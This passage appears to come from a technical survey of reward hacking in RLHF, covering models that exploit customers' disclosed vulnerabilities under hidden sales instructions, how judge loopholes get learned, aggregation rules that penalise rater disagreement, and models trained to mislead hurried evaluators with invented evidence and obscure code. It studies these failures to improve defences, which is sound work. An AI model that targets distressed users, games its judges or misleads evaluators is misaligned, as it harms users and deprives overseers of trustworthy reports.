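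### Models that use what customers disclose

More recent work shows that many models can exploit a person's weakness when given a reason to. In one test by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, an airline customer asks a model whether to take a 150-dollar voucher or a 420-dollar refund and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline gave it hidden instructions to promote the voucher, the model cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

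The researchers tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions. They first recorded which option each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. Some customers disclosed a vulnerability and others stated the opposite, for example that money wasn't an issue. The researchers measured how much the instruction increased the models' use of these disclosures as sales arguments, and defined targeting as how much larger that increase was for vulnerable customers than for the others.

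Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the option they had been told to, and 12 targeted customers who were distressed or short of money. In the nine open-source models, such arguments increased by 6.7 percentage points more for distressed customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers with money worries than for those with enough money. Customers who had nobody to talk to faced no extra pressure, and those who knew little about the subject faced slightly less pressure than well-informed ones.

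Newer models weren't consistently better or worse. The newest Gemini model in the study promoted the hidden goal about 20 points more often to users in distress, and to users with money worries, than to users without those problems. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it less often to users with money worries than to users with enough money. GPT-6.1-sol promoted it in at most 2.1 per cent of replies, so developers can build models that resist instructions to promote a hidden goal.

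This is evidence of what models can do, but it doesn't show what training on approval teaches them. The models were given their goal in an explicit instruction, whereas a model trained on ratings would have to discover by trial and error that exploiting distress raises its ratings. The study also used invented customers and single replies, and it didn't measure whether real people would follow the advice.

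Jiang and colleagues' results on detection help explain why filtering worked poorly in the experiment with gullible users. They asked language models without special training to separate exploitative sales arguments from ordinary ones, and the best were right about 62 per cent of the time on average. Smaller models they trained for this task reached 83 per cent when given both the customer's message and the reply. A trained filter might therefore do better than GPT-4o-mini did, but it would need examples of the vulnerabilities it has to catch, since the trained detectors did considerably worse on a type missing from their training data.

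### How often training must meet a rare reward

A model can learn an exploit by trial and error only if it sometimes tries the exploit on a rater who rewards it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied how often this has to happen. The raters were language models that judged answers to maths problems, and they sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:".

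The researchers define an exploit's exposure as the number of rewarded examples that training can expect to meet in each step:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, $p$ is the share that use the exploit, and $f$ is the chance that the judge accepts a response that uses it. A lesser weakness in the judge that the model often finds can matter more than the judge's worst weakness, which may never matter if the model doesn't find it.

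The 1.5-billion-parameter model they trained almost never produced such answers on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of the study's 14 patterns. The researchers therefore added the patterns to the model's earlier training data in known amounts. In their main experiment, an exploit took hold in 12 of 36 training runs, and the exploit with the highest exposure was the first to take hold in all 12. The exploit that the judge accepted most often was first in only six of them.

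The model collected between 234 and 804 rewards for each exploit before that exploit took hold. In the main experiment, no exploit with an exposure below about 1.9 per step took hold within the 300 steps of training, and in the three runs without added patterns, none took hold. But starting exposure predicts only which exploit takes hold first. In three follow-up runs, an exploit with a starting exposure of 0.89 to 1.46 later replaced the first one, because the judge accepted the later exploit more often.

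If an exploit works only on susceptible users, how often it succeeds during training also depends on their share of the population. Suppose 2 per cent of users are susceptible, the model tries the exploit in 1 per cent of conversations with them, and half of those attempts succeed. With 10,000 rated conversations per round, there would be one success per round, and the model might need hundreds of rounds to learn the exploit. With 10 million, there would be 1,000 successes in the first round. A model trained on ratings from a popular product could therefore quickly learn a tactic that never emerges in a small experiment.

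The threshold of a few hundred rewards comes from one small model and one kind of task, so it is only a rough guide. Exploits that develop gradually may need far fewer rewards. A single bracket either passes as an answer or doesn't, but a therapy chatbot can become a little more sympathetic to a bad idea at each step and earn slightly better ratings each time. That may be why the model in the experiment with gullible users learned so quickly, even though it began with almost no harmful replies to copy.

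Training methods that compare several replies to the same prompt can make rare successes count for more. Lyu and colleagues used one called GRPO, in which the model writes eight answers to each problem and learns from how far each answer's reward is above or below the group's average. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the group, an accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

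This is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20 per cent of answers and 0.7 when it accepts 64 per cent. Exploits took hold only on hard problems, where the model had few correct answers to compete with them. Booking-assistance is similar, because the tool always fails and an honest reply rarely pleases the user.

If the reward model can judge each reply in its context, this method would also help a model target susceptible users. An exploit aimed at one such user would compete only with other replies to that user, so other people's objections wouldn't lower its score.

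Blocking one exploit may only briefly delay the next. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the original exploit blocked, another took hold only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. A developer who wants to prevent this would need to measure the exposure of several exploits before training, separately for each group of users that the model can recognise.

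## Penalising disagreement, and errors that all raters share

An exploit that fools only some raters makes them disagree, so a developer could lower the reward of any response that raters disagree about, without knowing who fell for the exploit or what it was. How well this works depends on how many raters the exploit fools. If it fools all of them, it causes no disagreement to penalise.

### Rewards that fall when raters split

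The strictest version is the worst-case reward, which is the lowest score that any rater gives. A lower-quantile reward is more tolerant and uses a score near the bottom, such as the second lowest of ten. A variance-penalised reward starts from the mean score $\bar r$ and subtracts a multiple of the spread:

$$\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the score from rater $i$, $N$ is the number of raters, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

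Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study a family of rules that connects the mean to the minimum:

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the rule is defined as the mean. As $\alpha$ becomes more negative, low scores count for more, until only the lowest one matters. Positive values give high scores more weight, and the rule approaches the maximum as $\alpha$ increases.

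The table applies these rules to three replies, each scored by ten raters. Everyone gives the plain reply a 5. The flattering reply gets a 10 from the one rater it fools and a 5 from the other nine. The third reply is excellent and gets nine 9s, but one careless rater gives it a 1.

| Rule | Plain reply | Flattering reply | Excellent reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Park and colleagues' rule, $\alpha = -1$ | 5 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
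| Second-lowest score | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Lowest score | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 5 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

Using the lowest or second-lowest score removes the flattering reply's advantage, and the rule with $\alpha = -1$ cuts it from 0.5 to 0.1. Only the variance penalty puts the flattering reply below the plain one, even though no rater scored it lower. Under that penalty, one rater's higher score lowers the reply's overall score.

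If everyone starts from the same score and an exploit adds $g$ points for a share $s$ of raters, the variance-penalised reward changes by

$$s\,g - \lambda\,s(1-s)\,g^2$$

The exploit loses reward only when $\lambda(1-s)g$ is greater than 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and 10 per cent of raters susceptible, the exploit is penalised only if it adds more than 2.2 points, so one that adds one point still gains reward. A large enough $\lambda$ would penalise it too, but would also discourage good replies on which raters' tastes differ.

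### The cost of a veto

Under the worst-case rule, one careless low score puts the excellent reply below the plain one. Larger panels make this more likely. If each rater gives a careless low score 5 per cent of the time, a panel of ten gives at least one 40 per cent of the time, and a panel of 100 almost always does.

A lower quantile tolerates a few bad scores, but a rule that ignores one careless rater in ten also ignores the one rater in ten who spotted an invented citation. Eccentric raters are harder to deal with than careless ones because they object to the same thing every time, so the worst-case rule would teach the model to avoid that thing for everybody.

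A rater can also use the veto deliberately. Park and colleagues give an example in which raters divide their support between two answers. One rater favours the first answer by 60 per cent to 40, and all the others favour the second by 80 to 20. The developer takes the lowest support for each answer and rescales the two figures to add up to 100. If everyone is honest, the second answer wins by 67 to 33. If the dissenting rater claims to favour the first by about 87 to 13, the first answer wins by 60 to 40, which matches that rater's true preference. This works however many other raters there are.

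To prevent this, the researchers propose charging each rater for the loss that their report causes the others, which makes honesty the best strategy. Like the median method, the charge doesn't change the honest votes of raters who like flattery.

A cautious rule can even favour an exploit. In the earlier example of a chatbot that falsely promises students a college place, the promise pleases the one student in five whom the honest reply disappoints, raising the lowest score from 2 to 6 and reducing the variance from 4.0 to 2.6. All the rules in the table would reward the promise for the same reason that they would protect a minority with a genuine need. They discourage a model from fooling people who were already satisfied but increase the reward for fooling the least satisfied.

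### Finding the split in the data

Standard preference data makes disagreement hard to penalise. Most comparisons have only one label, and even a divided vote doesn't show which reply divided the raters. If they split 55 to 45, the votes for each reply have the same variance, so a penalty on that variance would lower both rewards equally. The developer needs to estimate how much raters disagree about each reply separately.

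The distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues provides one by predicting a range of rewards for each response. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and response $a$ beats response $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A reply that does well on average but often loses to weaker replies gets a wide curve. In another version, the reward model assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced reward values. In both, the spread represents differences between the people or instructions behind the labels. It therefore needn't disappear as the developer collects more data.

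The researchers tested the method on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters chose the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The reward models had no information about which instruction applied. The test used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A reward model failed on a prompt if it scored the harmful reply above a safe one. The cautious versions used the 0.01 quantile, the reward that a reply has a predicted 99 per cent chance of exceeding.

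| Reward model | Failures on jailbreak prompts | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution didn't help by itself, since both versions did worse than the standard model when the researchers used the mean. The improvement came from using the low quantile, which reduced helpfulness accuracy by about two percentage points compared with the standard model.

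These results show that a reward model can learn where its training data conflict without information about the source. But the conflict here was between two instructions, each covering about half the data. An exploit that fools a tenth of raters and leaves the rest indifferent would produce a much weaker pattern.

In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran the same test with a set of separate reward functions. To build the set, their method goes through the comparisons one at a time in random order. At each comparison, it discards the candidate functions that get it wrong, unless all the remaining candidates do. Different orders favour different groups of raters. The failure rate was 17.6 per cent with the average reward across the set and 15.0 per cent with the 10th percentile.

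The same cautious rule did badly with a set of functions from an older method. Failures barely fell, from 28.3 to 27.8 per cent, while helpfulness accuracy dropped from 67.5 to 50.4 per cent, about the same as guessing. The researchers say this happened because the older method didn't represent conflicting preferences well. A low percentile can reflect an objection only if some function in the set has learned it.

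### Reward models as stand-ins for raters

Researchers have also applied cautious rules to disagreement among reward models. Developers train a group of reward models for the same task, called an ensemble, and combine their scores as if they came from a panel. This is meant to prevent overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the predicted reward while the true quality of the replies falls.

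Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human raters. The large model labelled pairs of replies, and the researchers trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on those labels. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate the disagreement among real raters. They then optimised a language model's replies against the ensemble and used the large reward model to measure the result.

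With best-of-$N$ selection from up to 12,500 replies, all the ensemble rules beat a single reward model. The average improvement was up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The mean avoided overoptimisation when the labels were clean, but not when a quarter of them were wrong. The worst-case and variance-penalised rewards avoided it in both cases.

Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance.

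Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They found that ensembles worked better when members came from separate pretraining runs (the long first stage in which a language model learns from text) than when only the later fine-tuning differed. Even then, some exploits survived because every reward model in the ensemble made similar errors. Later research has tried to make ensembles more varied and reduce the computation they need. *UMM-RM* (2025), for instance, lists approaches that share most of a network between members, average the members' parameters, or combine specialised parts of one reward model.

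An ensemble is a poor substitute for a panel of people, though. Coste and colleagues trained all five reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed. If a tenth of the raters preferred flattery, each model would learn roughly the same 55 per cent preference, and the lowest of the five scores would still be higher for flattery. Disagreement between the models shows that the labels leave the reward uncertain, which can happen even when raters agree. The experiment also reversed labels at random, which resembles the errors of careless raters more than those of susceptible ones.

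A closer substitute would be a separate reward model for each rater. Park and colleagues make this practical by learning one description of responses from all raters' data, then fitting a short list of weights for each rater. Those weights must still be estimated from that rater's own comparisons, and in the worst case the resulting loss shrinks no faster than $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of weights and $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater.

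### When raters make the same mistake

Even when each rater's opinion is known perfectly, a penalty on disagreement weakens as an exploit fools more raters. In the next table, all raters start from the same score, the exploit adds 5 points to the score of each rater it fools, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| Raters fooled | Rise in mean score | Variance | Change in penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 2.25 | −0.6 |
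| 50% | 2.5 | 6.25 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 2.25 | +3.4 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 0 | +5.0 |

The variance is the same whether the exploit fools one rater in ten or nine in ten. When the exploit fools more than 60 per cent of raters, the rise in the mean outweighs the penalty, and when it fools all of them, there is no penalty.

This supports the view that the choice of aggregation rule matters less than the errors raters have in common. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, develop it mathematically for panels of automated judges. In a simple version of their model, judge $j$ gives a response the score

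$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $c$ is an error that all judges share, and $u_j$ is an error peculiar to judge $j$. The errors average zero across responses and are independent of each other. With $J$ judges, the variance of the panel's average error and the expected disagreement are

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

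Averaging over more judges shrinks the part of the error that is individual to each judge but leaves the part they all share unchanged. Disagreement depends only on the individual part, so judges can disagree widely while their average is accurate, or agree closely on a score that is badly wrong.

An exploit that fools a minority of raters adds both average error and disagreement. If it adds 5 points to the scores given by a tenth of the panel, the average error is 0.5, and adding more raters in the same mix wouldn't remove it. The fooled raters' scores also visibly differ from the rest, which doesn't happen when an exploit fools everyone.

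### How many independent raters a panel contains

If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of $J$ judges has the same error variance as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.3, ten judges are equivalent to 2.7 independent judges, and a hundred are equivalent to 3.3. The limit for a panel of any size is $1/\rho$, also about 3.3, so the last 90 judges add very little.

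Optimisation makes the remaining error more important, because it selects responses that the panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab show that when a model writes $K$ responses and the panel picks its favourite, the expected overrating from these errors is at most

$$\sqrt{2\,v\ln K}$$

where $v$ bounds the spread of the panel's average error, and equals its variance if the errors follow a bell curve. For 64 responses and individual judges whose errors have a standard deviation of one point, the limit is 2.9 points with one judge. At a correlation of 0.3, it is 1.75 points with ten judges and 1.60 with a hundred. Even an unlimited panel would only bring it down to 1.58.

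A developer can't measure the shared error from the scores alone. Each score is the response's true quality plus the rater's error, so adding some amount $h$ to the assumed quality and subtracting $h$ from every rater's error leaves all the scores, and the disagreement between them, unchanged. If ten raters each give a flattering reply a 7, the developer can't tell from those scores whether it deserves a 7, or deserves a 5 and has misled all of them by 2 points.

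The developer therefore needs outside evidence, such as verified answers or a more reliable judge. That judge will still make some mistakes, which look like shared errors of the panel when the two are compared. Using two outside checks can solve this, provided their errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. The part of the apparent error that shows up in both comparisons then belongs to the panel. Two specialists who trained together might make related errors.

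Afrin and Shihab also compared aggregation rules on maths problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and up to five automated judges chose among them. On 120 test problems, five judges picked a correct answer 10.0 per cent of the time using the mean of their scores, and 10.8 per cent using either the minimum or a penalty on disagreement, a difference of one problem. Using five judges instead of one raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points on average, so having several judges mattered more than the rule for combining their scores.

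This is limited evidence that the rule doesn't matter. The language model rarely produced a correct answer, so the test could have missed a moderate difference between rules. The test also used no human raters. In a separate test with four automated judges, the effective panel size was about 1.5, but people's weaknesses might be less similar than those of language models.

### Evaluators with too little time

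*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* provides evidence from people. The researchers trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which.

For the reading task, they hired 35 evaluators through the freelance platform Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, with access to the passage and the model's argument. For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

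RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators approved their output more often.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

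The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it could answer. After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong.

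As noted earlier, most evaluators made more errors after training, so discounting a gullible minority probably wouldn't have solved the problem. But that doesn't show that the same answers fooled them all.

How well the cautious rules work depends heavily on whether the evaluators made the same mistakes. Suppose five evaluators judge each wrong answer in the first row independently. A majority would approve 33 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 77 per cent after, so majority voting would make the deterioration worse. Requiring all five to approve would let through only 12 per cent after training. This would be a strong defence, but if each evaluator approved 80 per cent of correct answers, all five would approve only 33 per cent of them. If the five always made the same mistakes, however, requiring unanimity would change nothing, and 65 per cent of the wrong answers would still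 get through.

The programming results suggest that evaluators shared many mistakes. Their verdicts correlated at 0.49 with whether the program was correct and at 0.63 with each other. If correctness were all their verdicts shared, two evaluators would correlate at about $0.49^2$, or 0.24. Allowing for correctness leaves a correlation of roughly 0.5 between their errors, which would make ten evaluators equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. This is a rough estimate from one task and ten students, and the two published correlations may not come from the same judgements.

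A possible explanation is that the evaluators ran only a few simple tests. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 per program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, and this reward predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did. If every evaluator checks only simple cases, a program that fails on harder ones will fool them all, and the developer cannot detect the failure by combining their votes differently.

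More time might have helped the raters. The reference answers for the reading task came from three to five people who had no time limit, so careful readers could often find the right answer. The study is therefore better evidence of how hurried raters judge than of how well people can judge. But paid raters and chatbot users are often in a hurry. A developer can give raters more time or better tools without deciding whose ratings count.

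More recently, Wang (2026) found a similar pattern in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using automated judges in place of the evaluators. Wang trained small language models on maths problems, rewarding answers that a judge marked correct. With a judge of 3 billion parameters, the share of the smaller model's answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 per cent, while the model's accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the share accepted rose only from 47 to 58 per cent, and accuracy stayed at 33 per cent.

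Wang also rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct. The larger model's accuracy then rose by 5.4 percentage points, a gain it had not made with any judge, but the smaller model showed no clear improvement. Within each family, larger judges were harder to fool, but size wasn't the only factor. Judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families later accepted between about 37 and 85 per cent of the kinds of wrong answer they had initially rejected. Each training run used a single judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much a mixed panel would have helped.
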